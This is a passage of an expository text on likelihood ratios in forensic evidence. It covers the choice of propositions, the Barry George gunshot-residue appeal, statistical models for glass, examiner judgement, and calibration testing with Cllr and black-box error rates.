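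The defence lawyer points out that the defendant denies leaving the DNA and has not accused strangers in particular, so H2 should be that someone else left it. To find the probability of a match under this H2, the scientist has to say how probable it is, if someone else left the DNA, that it was the brother. Suppose the scientist gives the brother a 1 percent share of H2 and strangers the other 99 percent. If the profile is certain to match when the DNA is the defendant's, then

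$$LR = \frac{1}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.005} = \frac{1}{0.00005099} \approx 19{,}600$$

The LR has fallen by a factor of about 50. The brother is assigned only 1 percent of the probability under H2 but accounts for 98 percent of the denominator, so the rarity of the profile among strangers now barely affects the LR. Even if no stranger shared the profile, the LR could not rise above 20,000.

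| Brother's share of H2 | LR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | about 667,000 |
| 0.1% | about 167,000 |
| 1% | about 19,600 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 100% | 200 |

A laboratory cannot measure the brother's share. One percent would be reasonable if the brother and 99 unrelated men had the same opportunity to leave the DNA. It would be too high if the brother was abroad and too low if he lives next door to the victim. The share is a prior probability, like the juror's weight for the lodger's shoe, except that here an expert has to supply it, using the kind of evidence that experts are supposed to leave to the fact-finder. This intrudes less on the fact-finder's role than testifying that the defendant probably left the DNA, because the scientist still does not say how probable that is.

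People who recommend LRs accept the arithmetic. Hicks and colleagues say that a proposition covering several possibilities turns the LR into a ratio of weighted likelihoods, which they would call a Bayes factor. They limit the difficulty by considering only the alternatives that matter in the case, so the scientist would include a brother if the circumstances raise him as a possibility, but not every relative. When important details of an activity are unknown, Biedermann, Champod and colleagues recommend giving each possibility a probability, disclosing it, and varying it to see how much the LR changes. The table above does this for the brother. Showing the prior is better than hiding it, but somebody still has to decide which prior to use.

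The police could test the brother, or the scientist could avoid choosing by reporting both simple LRs, a million against a stranger and 200 against the brother. Consider a juror who thinks the defendant, the brother and each of 99 strangers equally likely to have left the DNA. The prior odds for the defendant, the brother and the strangers as a group are then 1 to 1 to 99. The juror multiplies each number by the probability of a match, which gives 1 to 0.005 to 0.000099, so the probability that the defendant left the DNA is about 99.5 percent. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 100 by the combined LR of 19,600 gives the same answer. Separate LRs let the juror set the prior, but they require more numbers and arithmetic and would become unmanageable with a dozen relatives.

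### When an LR of 1 is not neutral

Restricting H2 to strangers avoids the weighting, but then the two propositions are not exhaustive, meaning they don't cover every possibility. Fenton and Neil object that an LR for such a pair does not measure the value of the evidence at all. H1 may not become more probable when the LR is above 1, and its probability may change when the LR is 1.

Suppose exactly one of three equally probable propositions is true, and the findings have a probability of 0.5 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 0 under the third. The LR of the first against the second is 1, but the findings raise the probability of the first from one third to one half because they eliminate the third. An LR can also favour a proposition that the findings make less probable. If the findings instead have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 under the three propositions, the LR of the first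 against the second is 2, but the probability of the first falls from one third to one sixth because the findings strongly favour the third.

*Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence* (Fenton, 2016) gives an example with identical twins. DNA from a crime scene matches Fred's profile, which one person in 10,000 has. Fred's lawyer proposes that Fred's twin Joe left the DNA, notes that the LR of Fred against Joe is 1, and asks the judge to exclude the match as worthless. If Fred, Joe and an unknown person were equally likely sources before the match, it raises the probability that Fred left the DNA from 33 percent to just under 50 percent. If a good alibi had reduced Joe's probability to 2 percent, with the rest divided equally between Fred and the unknown person, the match raises Fred's probability from 49 percent to about 96 percent.

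Both camps agree that an LR of 1 leaves the odds between Fred and Joe unchanged. They disagree about whether the two propositions must be exhaustive before an expert may report an LR. Jackson and colleagues say they need not be, but Fenton points out that an earlier guide in the same Royal Statistical Society series says they must. Biedermann, Hicks and colleagues (2014) answered the objection in *On the use of the likelihood ratio for forensic evaluation*, a letter to *Science & Justice*, and Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2014) replied in the same issue. Hicks and colleagues now ask for propositions that are exhaustive in the context of the case if possible, and say absolute exhaustiveness is neither feasible nor desirable.

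Fenton and Neil are right that a judge should not exclude evidence merely because its LR is 1 for some pair of propositions. But their remedy, making H2 the denial of H1, brings back the problem of the brother. When the possibilities within H2 make the findings unequally probable, the LR depends on the prior probabilities of those possibilities. An expert can then report an LR that needs no priors, or one that always shows which way the findings moved the probability of H1, but not one that does both.

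Hicks and colleagues' restriction to the context of the case works as long as everyone agrees that the omitted possibilities are negligible, but courts do not always discuss those possibilities. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* examines a Dutch murder case in which the first court compared the prosecution's account, that the defendant killed the victim, with the defendant's, that a robber jumped from the bushes and did it. Nobody at that trial explicitly discussed whether something else had happened.

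### The particle in Barry George's pocket

In April 1999 someone shot dead Jill Dando, a well-known British television presenter, outside her London home. About a year later the police took a coat from Barry George's flat. Robin Keeley, a forensic scientist, found a single particle of gunshot residue in an inside pocket. The particle was about a hundredth of a millimetre across and made of the same elements as residue from the shooting. A jury convicted George of murder in 2001.

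At the trial, Keeley considered each occasion on which the coat might have picked up the particle innocently and called each one most unlikely. This gave the jury the denominator of a likelihood ratio but not the numerator. In *George v R* (2007), the Court of Appeal observed that nobody had asked Keeley how likely such a particle was to be in the pocket of someone who had fired a gun a year before.

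Ian Evett, who had helped to develop Case Assessment and Interpretation, met Keeley a few months after the verdict and asked him for both probabilities. Keeley estimated the probability of finding one or a few particles at 1 in 100 if George was the man who shot Dando, and 1 in 100 if he was not, so the LR was 1. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the evidence had misled the jury about the particle. At the retrial the judge excluded the particle evidence, and the jury acquitted George.

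In *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value* (2014), Fenton, Daniel Berger and others dispute that the particle was neutral. They argue that the judgment mixes up levels of proposition and uses pairs that are not exhaustive, and that its reasoning, taken literally, may mean the particle supports the prosecution. The judgment does contain several pairs. Keeley's is exhaustive, since George either shot Dando or did not. A later report by the Forensic Science Service compared "Mr George is the man who shot Ms Dando" with "Mr George had nothing to do with the incident", which omits the possibility that George was involved but did not fire. The court's own summary concerns the particle's source, and describes the particle as no more likely to have come from a gun George fired than from somewhere else.

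These are not equivalent. Suppose that a gunman has a 1 percent chance of carrying a particle from the shooting in his pocket a year later, and that anyone, including him, has a 1 percent chance of carrying one from elsewhere. The two sources are equally improbable, as the court said. But the gunman could have picked up a particle either way, so he has a 1.98 percent chance of having exactly one, while an innocent man has a 1 percent chance. This gives an LR of about 2 for the proposition that George shot Dando. Keeley's answers, taken literally, were about the total chance of finding a particle and give an LR of 1. But Evett described them as ballpark figures, and they are too rough to distinguish an LR of 1 from an LR of 2.

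The court also wrote that "there was an even chance that it had resulted from innocent contamination". Equal probabilities for the findings do not imply this. An LR of 1 does not change the probability, based on the other evidence, that George was the gunman, so the chance would be even only for someone who already thought he was as likely as not to be the gunman.

Jackson and colleagues accept that the particle was neutral, and think the case shows the value of settling the probabilities in advance. If Keeley had done this before examining the coat, he would have predicted that he would most probably find nothing, and that finding nothing would also have an LR of 1. They add that a particle like this could matter against a defendant who claimed never to have fired a gun, whereas George was a self-confessed gun enthusiast. The court similarly said that evidence which proves nothing by itself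 can become relevant alongside other evidence.

*Barry George case* (2013), a blog post about Fenton and Berger's paper, takes no position on George's guilt, but accepts that the residue may have been weaker evidence than the original trial implied, which may have been enough to cast doubt on the conviction. That seems right, because an LR of 2 would have fallen almost as far short of what the jury was led to believe as an LR of 1.

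## Where the numbers come from and whether there is a true value

Once the propositions and the relevant population are settled, somebody has to supply two probabilities. In the shoe example, the 0.01 would come from a survey of other shoes, but the 0.8 was a judgement about crumbling soil and an extra month of wear. Forensic scientists likewise get likelihood ratios (LRs) either by fitting a statistical model to measurements from the relevant population or by assigning the probabilities themselves from training and experience.

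### A calculation for glass

A burglar breaks a window, and the police find a fragment of glass on a suspect's jumper. H1 is that the fragment came from the window, and H2 is that it came from another source. The laboratory measures refractive index, which is how strongly the glass bends light. The measurement is continuous, so two fragments of one window never agree exactly, and the laboratory cannot simply count the share of windows that match.

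Lindley's 1977 paper dealt with this using a model with two levels. Fragments of one window differ slightly from each other, and the averages of different windows differ much more. The numbers below are invented:

- The averages of windows in the relevant population follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 1.5180, with a standard deviation of 0.0020.
- Fragments of a single window follow a normal curve around that window's average, with a standard deviation of 0.0001.
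- Four fragments of the broken window have an average of 1.5200, and the fragment from the jumper measures 1.5201.

The numerator is the probability of measuring 1.5201 if the fragment came from the broken window. The best estimate of that window's average is 1.5200, with an uncertainty of 0.0001/√4, or 0.00005, because it is based on four fragments. The jumper fragment varies by another 0.0001. Variances add, so the measurement should fall around 1.5200 with a standard deviation of √(0.0001² + 0.00005²), about 0.00011. Any exact value has a probability of zero, so the calculation uses the height of the probability curve, which gives the probability of landing in a narrow band around the value. For a band 0.0001 wide, that probability is about 0.24.

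The denominator is the probability of the same measurement if the fragment came from another window. The standard deviation is now √(0.0020² + 0.0001²), which is barely more than 0.0020, and 1.5201 is about one standard deviation above the centre. The probability of a measurement in the same band is about 0.0115, so the LR is 0.24/0.0115, or about 21.

The general formula, which *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* takes from Lindley, is

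$$LR = \frac{\int f(x \mid \theta)\, f(y \mid \theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int f(x \mid \theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta \;\times\; \int f(y \mid \theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

Here x is the measurement from the window, y is the measurement from the jumper, θ is the true average of a source, and f is the height of the relevant curve. The numerator uses one θ for both measurements, while the denominator uses a separate θ for each. Nobody knows any window's average exactly, so the integrals average over every possible θ, weighted by how common it is among windows.

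The next table repeats the calculation for other fragments, and for a second, more unusual window with an average of 1.5240.

| Difference between fragment and window | LR, window at 1.5200 | LR, window at 1.5240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | 21 | 1,200 |
| 0.0002 | 6.5 | 410 |
| 0.0003 | 0.9 | 63 |
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

A difference of 0.0003 is very slight evidence against the common window but fairly strong evidence for the unusual one, because hardly any other window would come that close to it.

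Some laboratories reduce each comparison to a single score, such as the distance between the two measurements, and model how the scores are distributed for pairs from the same source and for pairs from different sources. This method needs less data and works better for evidence with many features, but it ignores how rare the measured values are. With the same invented figures, the distance of 0.0001 alone gives an LR of about 17 for both windows, while the full model gives 21 for one and 1,200 for the other.

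Either kind of model needs measurements from the relevant population. A random sample would be ideal, but scientists usually have to use whatever collection is available. Occasionally they gather a sample for a particular case. After a girl was murdered in the Scottish town of Biggar in 1967, investigators found a bite mark on her body that showed distinctive teeth like those of a 17-year-old suspect. They examined 90 other boys of his age and found that such teeth were not at all common. Few investigations can do this, and courts may have to consider the choice of population, as they did for shoes in the English appeal *R v T*.

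### Numbers from an examiner's experience

Often there is no database. Nobody has measured how often a shoe worn for another month would still agree with a mark in crumbling soil, so an examiner has to estimate the LR's numerator by judgment. Gittelson and colleagues think this is acceptable. They argue that even a purely qualitative opinion should come from asking how probable the findings are under each proposition. They worry that if scientists may use LRs only when they have good data, experts without data will feel free to abandon logic and go back to declaring identifications.

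Morrison agrees about the logic but rejects LRs that rest on an examiner's judgement when nobody has calibrated them or validated them by testing them on cases with known answers. People are often mistaken about how they reached a conclusion, so no one else can check the reasoning, and an examiner who has heard about the rest of the case may be biased without knowing it. Morrison thinks subjective LRs delay the move to measurements and models, though some of his colleagues see them as a step in the right direction.

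Using a model also takes judgement, as Morrison accepts, because someone has to decide whether the data represent the relevant population and the conditions of the case. But the scientist can make that decision before examining the items, without knowing which side it will help, whereas an examiner who judges the probabilities directly has already seen the shoe and the mark.

Researchers can test whether examiners estimate such probabilities well. A project funded by the US National Institute of Justice had measured how often various features occur in the handwriting of American adults. In the two weeks before the results came out, Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018), in *What do the experts know?*, showed 60 of the features to 18 handwriting experts who did court work and 77 people with no training, and asked them to estimate the percentage of American adults whose writing contained each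 one. One feature was a printed lower-case z made with two strokes. Lewandowsky, in *Who kidnapped Charles Lindbergh, Jr?*, gives the true figure as about 2 in 100.

The experts' estimates were wrong by 21 percentage points on average, and the novices' by 26. The American experts did slightly better than the other experts, averaging 20 points. According to Martire and colleagues, someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have been wrong by 25 points. The best individual was wrong by 18.5. The error fell to 14.7 points when the researchers pooled everyone's answers with a statistical model. The model corrected for each person's habitual errors and gave more weight to the more precise people.

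Average error is an imperfect guide to how well people would estimate LRs, because LRs depend on ratios. Suppose a suspect and the writer of a disputed note both always make a z with two strokes. If 2.1 percent of people do this, the LR is about 48. An examiner who overestimates the frequency by 21 points reports an LR of about 4, which understates the evidence. An examiner who guesses 0.2 percent is wrong by less than two points but reports an LR of 500, which overstates the evidence about tenfold. For a feature that three-quarters of people share, an error of 20 points hardly matters. Average error can also make people who know little look accurate. One participant gave middling answers to almost everything and had a much lower error than another whose answers followed the true frequencies but were scattered widely around them.

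The study tested only eighteen experts on one part of the job, since casework also requires judging how much one person's writing varies. Still, these handwriting experts were only modestly better than novices at saying how common features of handwriting are. Martire and colleagues advise caution about LRs that rest on experience, and that seems right. Examiners can avoid this particular problem by looking up the frequencies, which the project has now published.

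### Whether an LR can be true

Gittelson and colleagues say that there is no true LR for the handwriting experts to have missed. One of the propositions is true and the other is false, but a probability describes somebody's state of knowledge, and so does a ratio of two probabilities. The expert and the fact-finder each have their own LR, and neither is an estimate of a third value. Berger and Slooten take the same view in their 2016 paper, *The LR does not exist*.

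The shoe mark helps to show why no single LR is the true one. An examiner who looks only at size might correctly report an LR of 10, and one who also looks at the pattern might correctly report 160. A third might also study the wear, and a fourth the damage, and each would have a different LR because each knows more than the last. The only natural stopping point would be an examiner who knew everything, including which shoe made the mark, and that examiner's LR would be zero or infinite.

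The figures used to calculate an LR can still be wrong. The share of American adults who make a z with two strokes is a matter of fact, and an examiner who puts it at 23 percent is wrong. Gittelson and colleagues do not deny this. They say that an expert's probabilities are not arbitrary, and cite calibration and validation studies as evidence.

### Whether to report an interval

Scientists usually give a measurement with a margin of error, and many people expect the same of an LR. A special issue of the journal *Science & Justice* was devoted to whether this makes sense. In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, Taroni and colleagues (2016) argued that it does not, because an LR already expresses uncertainty and a confidence interval around it would be an attempt to put a probability on a probability.

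An LR can already include the uncertainty that comes from a limited survey, without a separate interval. Suppose a laboratory surveys 200 shoes at random and two agree with the mark. The sample share is 1 percent, but the true share could easily be half or twice that. A scientist who thought beforehand that every share was equally likely would give the next shoe a probability of (2 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 1.5 percent, of agreeing. With a numerator of 0.8, the LR is about 54, compared with 80 if the scientist had used the sample share. If the laboratory had surveyed 20,000 shoes and found 200 that agreed, the same method would give an LR of almost exactly 80.

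People who want an interval would add that, after the small survey, the scientist is 95 percent sure the true share is between about 0.3 and 3.5 percent, which gives LRs from about 23 to 260. After the large survey, the LR interval is only about 70 to 92.

Taroni and colleagues are right about anyone working out their own odds. A person who is unsure of the share should average over the possible shares to get one probability, then multiply their prior odds by 54. Multiplying by 23 or 260 would be a mistake, and Bayes' rule does not use the interval.

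But the people who read an expert's report can't tell from the LR alone how much data is behind it. Suppose another laboratory finds 297 matching shoes out of 20,000, which also gives an LR of about 54. If the defence then surveyed another 500 shoes and found no matches, the LR based on 200 shoes would rise to about 187, while the other would hardly move. A lawyer deciding whether to pay for another survey needs to know how much the LR could change. Either an interval or a plain statement that the laboratory looked at 200 shoes and two matched would help, and a juror would probably find the statement easier to understand.

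An interval of this kind also accounts only for chance variation in sampling. It assumes that the laboratory sampled at random from the right population. If the laboratory surveyed only the customers of one sports shop, the true share could be well outside the interval. Gittelson and colleagues complain that measurement specialists tend to concentrate on the uncertainties they know how to calculate, which may be a small part of the total.

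### Models that survive every check

Experts leave prior odds to the fact-finder because judging the rest of the case is outside their expertise. Lund and Iyer think the same reasoning applies to choosing a statistical model. Training helps statisticians think of models that might describe the data and use diagnostic tests to eliminate those that fit badly. But several models will usually pass every test, and Lund and Iyer argue that expertise then can't help the statistician choose between them. On their view, the choice is a personal preference, and a report that gives only the chosen model's LR presents that preference as science.

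Their coin-tossing machine shows how this happens. After five heads and then three tails, three people with different models of the machine gave the next toss probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.325 of landing heads. The first assumed a fair machine, which five heads in eight tosses give no reason to doubt. The second treated every bias as equally likely before the tosses, which gives (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6.

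The figure of 0.325 uses only tosses that followed a tail, but nobody saw the toss before the first one. If it was heads, the same rule gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.25. If it was tails, the first head also followed a tail, and the rule gives (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.4. The average of the two is 0.325. Strictly, Bayes' rule gives more weight to an earlier head, because a run of heads is more probable after a head, so the answer should be about 0.289. The correction does not affect the argument, since the three people still disagree and nobody can tell from eight tosses which of them has the right model. Lund and Iyer conclude that the useful information to pass on is the sequence of tosses, along with anything known about the machine.

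The same problem can greatly change an LR for glass. The earlier calculation assumed that window averages follow a normal curve. The figures below instead use a Student's t curve with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same centre and standard deviation. Its tails are thicker, so very unusual windows are less rare. In each row, the fragment differs from the window by 0.0001.

| Average of the broken window | LR, normal curve | LR, thick-tailed curve |
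|---|---|---|
| 1.5200 | 21 | 25 |
| 1.5240 | 1,200 | 660 |
| 1.5270 | 350,000 | 4,800 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the LR for the first window, but it changes the LR for the last by a factor of more than 70. The data will not always show which curve is better. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* compares two models of how glass varies between sources, both fitted to a public database of 62 objects with five fragments from each. A sample of 62 windows would rarely include one as unusual as 1.5270 under either curve, and the usual tests would often reject neither. For a juror with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an LR of 350,000 makes it 99.7 percent probable that the fragment came from the window, and an LR of 4,800 makes it 83 percent probable.

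Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, proposed that experts show how far the LR depends on such choices. The expert sets criteria for a reasonable model and reports the range of LRs from the models that meet them. Stricter criteria leave fewer models and a narrower range. Lund and Iyer call the ordered sets of assumptions a lattice and the resulting ranges an uncertainty pyramid. A court could then see, for instance, that the LR of 350,000 depends on assuming a normal curve far from the centre, where there are almost no data.

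Gittelson and colleagues reply that every probability rests on judgements, even for the roll of a die, so the same objection applies to any summary an expert could give, including a categorical identification. They say that experts already explain their choices and face questions about them in court, and that a court is entitled to the best available evaluation, not a perfect one. They also point out that the choice of model often accounts for only a small part of the possible variation in an LR, compared with other choices such as the propositions.

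This is a good answer to anyone who would replace LRs with identifications, but Lund and Iyer do not propose that. Every report depends on choices, but that does not show that an expert should report the result of only one of them. A range also depends on choices, because someone has to decide which models are reasonable enough to include. Lund and Iyer admit that nobody can consider every model, so a plausible one may give an LR outside the range.

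Their other suggestion, to pass on the data, works better for eight coin tosses than for glass. A juror can look at five heads and three tails and form a view, but few could do much with hundreds of glass measurements without a statistician's help. The statistician could reasonably give the court a single LR for the window at 1.5200, where the two curves give 21 and 25, but should report the LR from each curve for the window at 1.5270.

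## How likelihood ratios are tested against known cases

A statistician who cannot choose between two curves for window glass can test both on pairs of fragments whose sources the laboratory knows. Coherence does not help them choose, because both curves give coherent answers. The juror whose likelihood ratio (LR) was 800 when it should have been 160 also gave coherent answers.

To test LRs against known cases, researchers collect pairs of items, some from the same source and some from different sources. An examiner or a program assigns an LR to each pair without knowing which kind it is, and the researchers compare the LRs with the truth. A test for the shoe mark would need marks in soil, from shoes that people then wore for another month, since the 0.8 in the numerator allowed for both. Using neat prints on paper would overstate how well the examiner performs in casework. Morrison holds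 that testing under the conditions of the case is the only way to know how well a method performs under them. Such material is scarce, and Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) note in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* that laboratories sometimes need a two-stage test that uses samples collected in the laboratory.

### Calibration

Suppose a program compares 10,000 same-source pairs and 10,000 different-source pairs, and reports an LR of about 1,000 for 600 of the same-source pairs and 20 of the different-source pairs. That LR is 30 times as common among the same-source pairs, so anyone given an LR of 1,000 by this program should treat it as 30. A juror who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the source was the same, and accepted the reported LR, would reach a probability of 50 percent, when the test results support about 3 percent.

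A method is calibrated if each value it reports turns up that many times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. This is the rule that the LR of the LR is the LR, applied to counts of real pairs instead of one person's probabilities. Buckleton, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with weather forecasts in *Calibration of STRmix LRs following the method of Hannig et al*, a check on a program for interpreting DNA. If it rains on about half of the days given a 50 percent chance of rain, the forecaster's probabilities look sensible. One wet day would tell you almost nothing about the forecaster, and one case tells you almost nothing about an LR. According to *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science*, nobody can know how accurate the LR is in a particular case, but a method can be more or less accurate.

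A useful method needs both calibration and discrimination. A method discriminates well if it gives higher LRs to same-source pairs than to different-source pairs. A program that gives every pair an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't separate the two kinds of pair. A program can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Squaring every LR, for example, would keep the pairs in the same order but turn the shoe mark's 80 into 6,400.

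### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

Many programs produce only a score, which is higher when two items look more like a same-source pair. Pairs with known sources can turn the score into an LR. In an example from Morrison's *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, the scores of different-source pairs follow a normal curve centred on 3 and those of same-source pairs a normal curve centred on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a score of 5.5, the same-source curve has a height of 0.352 and the other a height of 0.0175, so the LR is about 20. Doing this for every score gives a straight line:

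$$\ln LR = 3 \times \text{score} - 13.5$$

A score of 4.5, halfway between the two centres, has an LR of 1, and each further point multiplies the LR by about 20.

Real scores seldom form two bell curves of equal width. Statisticians therefore usually use logistic regression, which keeps the straight line but chooses the slope and intercept that make the known answers most probable. If the data contain more pairs of one kind than the other, the statistician subtracts the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, because otherwise the result would be posterior odds for that particular set of pairs. Morrison warns that the output may still be far from calibrated, since a straight line cannot fit scores whose distributions require a curve.

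The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower LR. Suppose a program gives LRs of 80, 20 and 0.5 to three same-source pairs, and 0.01, 0.1 and 4 to three different-source pairs. In ascending order of LR, the pairs are different, different, same, different, same and same. The third and fourth are out of order, so PAV pools them into one group, half of which is same-source. The two lowest pairs then get an LR of 0, the pooled pairs get 1, and the two highest get an infinite LR.

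A court should not accept an infinite LR based on two pairs. Adding imaginary observations keeps the values finite, as when the scientist changed 2 shoes out of 200 to 3 out of 202. Morrison objects that PAV fits chance features of its training data and so performs badly on new data. His method instead transforms the scores so that their distributions are closer to the pair of normal curves that a perfectly calibrated system could have. The spread of those curves depends on their average in the way Turing found.

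### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Researchers often summarise a test in one number, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed it in 2006 for programs that recognise speakers. The formula is

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers the same-source pairs, of which there are N_s, and the second covers the N_d different-source pairs. Each term is a penalty. It measures how little probability someone who began at even odds would give to the truth after using the LR. With an LR of 80, that person gives a same-source pair a probability of 80/81, and the penalty is −log₂(80/81), or 0.018. The six LRs from the PAV example give:

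| Truth | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 80 | 0.018 |
| Same source | 20 | 0.070 |
| Same source | 0.5 | 1.585 |
| Different source | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Different source | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Different source | 4 | 2.322 |

The average penalty is 0.558 for the same-source pairs and 0.825 for the different-source pairs, so Cllr is about 0.69. A perfect program has a Cllr of 0. A program that always reports an LR of 1, which supports neither conclusion, has a penalty of 1 for every pair and a Cllr of 1. Nearly all of the 0.69 comes from the two LRs that supported the wrong conclusion. If the program had reported 400 instead of 4 for the last pair, Cllr would have been about 1.75, worse than if it had reported 1 for every pair.

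Cllr also penalizes LRs that are too strong or too weak. The penalties for the 600 same-source and 20 different-source pairs that received an LR of 1,000 add up to about 200. If the program had reported 30 for all of them, the total would have been about 127, the lowest that any single value could give. If it had reported 10, the total would have been about 152. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that you get the best expected result by reporting what you really think.

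Researchers separate poor discrimination from poor calibration by recalculating Cllr after applying PAV to the test results. In the six-pair example this gives 0.33, which they attribute to poor discrimination, and they attribute the other 0.36 to poor calibration. But PAV uses the known answers to adjust the results, so it will usually make some correction even when a program is perfectly calibrated, especially with only six pairs. Morrison (2021) argues in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* that measures of calibration based on PAV are not meaningful in casework.

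Cllr reflects value judgments that a court might not share. It penalizes an LR of 4 for a different-source pair as much as an LR of 1/4 for a same-source pair, although many people think misleading evidence against an innocent person is worse. Cllr also assumes even prior odds. Researchers can use an empirical cross-entropy plot to show the penalty at other prior odds.

Van Lierop and colleagues looked for typical values in 136 publications on automated or partly automated LR systems, 80 of which reported a Cllr. They tabulated results from the tests most like casework:

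| Discipline | Lowest Cllr | Highest Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, paint, ink and other materials | 0.0002 | 0.72 |
| Fingermarks | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Signatures | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Speaker recognition | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Authorship | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| Face comparison | 0.002 | 1.66 |
| DNA | none reported | none reported |

Most Cllr values for materials were below 0.4 and most for signatures were around 0.6, but the test data seem to matter as much as the method. One publication on faces reported values from 0.12 to 1.66 on proficiency tests from seven years. Van Lierop and colleagues still could not say what a good Cllr is, and asked researchers to test their systems on shared public datasets. They suggested that DNA researchers may ignore the measure partly because good single-person samples would score almost zero. Glass systems have continued to improve, and the neural network in *Feature-Based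 Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) had a Cllr of 0.0225 in a typical run.

A good Cllr does not show that a method gives the only correct LR. In the earlier glass example, the distance between the measurements gave an LR of 17 for both windows, while the full model gave a far higher LR for the unusual one. Both methods are calibrated if the assumptions about glass are right. Some statisticians would ban methods that ignore rarity. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, replies that every class of calibrated system scores better under strictly proper scoring rules than leaving the prior odds unchanged, though the best-performing systems are generally the hardest to build. That advantage holds on average, but may not hold for a particular defendant. If the broken window were of exactly average glass, the full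 model would give an LR of about 12, while the distance method would still give 17.

### Finding where a method exaggerates

Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, devised a test to find which of a system's LRs are wrong, and by how much. A single number for the whole system cannot show this. They sort the LRs into ranges, such as 100 to 1,000, and use the different-source pairs in each range to work out how many same-source pairs should be there. In the invented example, 0.2 percent of different-source pairs received an LR of 1,000. If that LR were right, 200 percent of same-source pairs should have received it, which is impossible. Only 6 percent did, so the program overstated the evidence about 33-fold. Hannig and Iyer also calculate a confidence interval to show whether chance could explain the discrepancy.

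One of the published systems they tested compared car paint by seven chemical measurements, using samples from 36 cars. It discriminated very well, giving a same-source pair a higher LR than a different-source pair about 98 percent of the time. But when it reported an LR of 12,000, it overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The LR should therefore have been 12 at most, and the evidence may have favoured different sources. The system multiplied seven LRs together as if the measurements were independent, although each was a ratio to the same eighth compound, which may explain much of the exaggeration.

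A fingerprint system overstated the strength of the evidence when its likelihood ratios (LRs) were between 1/100 and 10,000, while an ink system was close to calibrated. A glass system understated LRs below 10 and overstated those between 10 and 1,000. Hannig and Iyer had too few data to judge its larger LRs.

Modelling errors can persist even with a lot of data. In a simulation, Hannig and Iyer fitted normal curves to 100,000 same-source and 100,000 different-source measurements that were not normally distributed, and the resulting LRs understated the strength of the evidence two- to threefold. Their test detected the problem every time with that many pairs, and about three times in four with 100 same-source and 5,000 different-source pairs.

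An older check uses Turing's result that LRs for different-source pairs should average 1. This is a weak test because even a correct program can fail it. Suppose one person in a million has any given DNA profile, and the program correctly reports an LR of a million for a match and 0 otherwise. In 10,000 comparisons between different people there will almost certainly be no match, so the average will be 0. If there is one match, the average will be 100. A miscalibrated system can also pass if it overstates some LRs and understates others.

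The same scarcity makes very large LRs hard to check by any method. A laboratory that gets no LR of a million or more in 10,000 different-source comparisons can be 95 percent confident only that such LRs occur in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000. If half of the same-source pairs reach a million, the test supports an LR of about 1,700. Comparing every item with every other produces many more pairs. For example, 40 inks make 780 different-source pairs, and 1,415 inks would make a million. But those pairs reuse the same items, so one odd ink affects 39 of the 780.

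LRs outside the range of the test data depend on the model, so some researchers have suggested capping the LRs that a system may report. LRs for single-person DNA profiles have better support than those for most evidence, because the model rests on well-developed genetic theory. Even for these profiles, laboratory mistakes limit the LR. If a mix-up would produce a false match once in 10,000 cases, a profile that one person in a million shares has an LR of about 9,900 instead of one million.

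### Error rates and the black box

In its 2016 report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a different kind of test, the black-box study, in which many examiners each judge many pairs and researchers count the mistakes. PCAST proposed it because fingerprint, firearms and footwear examiners rely heavily on judgement, and researchers cannot easily check each step of their reasoning. PCAST said that an examiner who declares an identification in court should report the false-positive rate, which is how often examiners in the studies declared an identification when the pair came from different sources, and the sensitivity, which is how often they did so when the pair came from the same source.

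The LR of an identification is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, as in Thompson's fingerprint model. A sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 50 give an LR of 40. PCAST and its critics therefore agree more than it might seem, but they evaluate different findings. PCAST's figures measure the strength of an examiner's declared identification as evidence, while the critics want to measure the strength of the agreement between this mark and this shoe.

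The case for counting mistakes was strong, because nobody had counted them in much of forensic science. A PCAST summary reported clear evidence of reliability for two of seven methods and no empirical tests for three. When PCAST asked for studies it had missed, the US Justice Department eventually said it had none to add. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016), a blog post about the report, gives the error rate in the FBI's fingerprint studies as 1 in 600, or 1 in 300 after allowing for chance.

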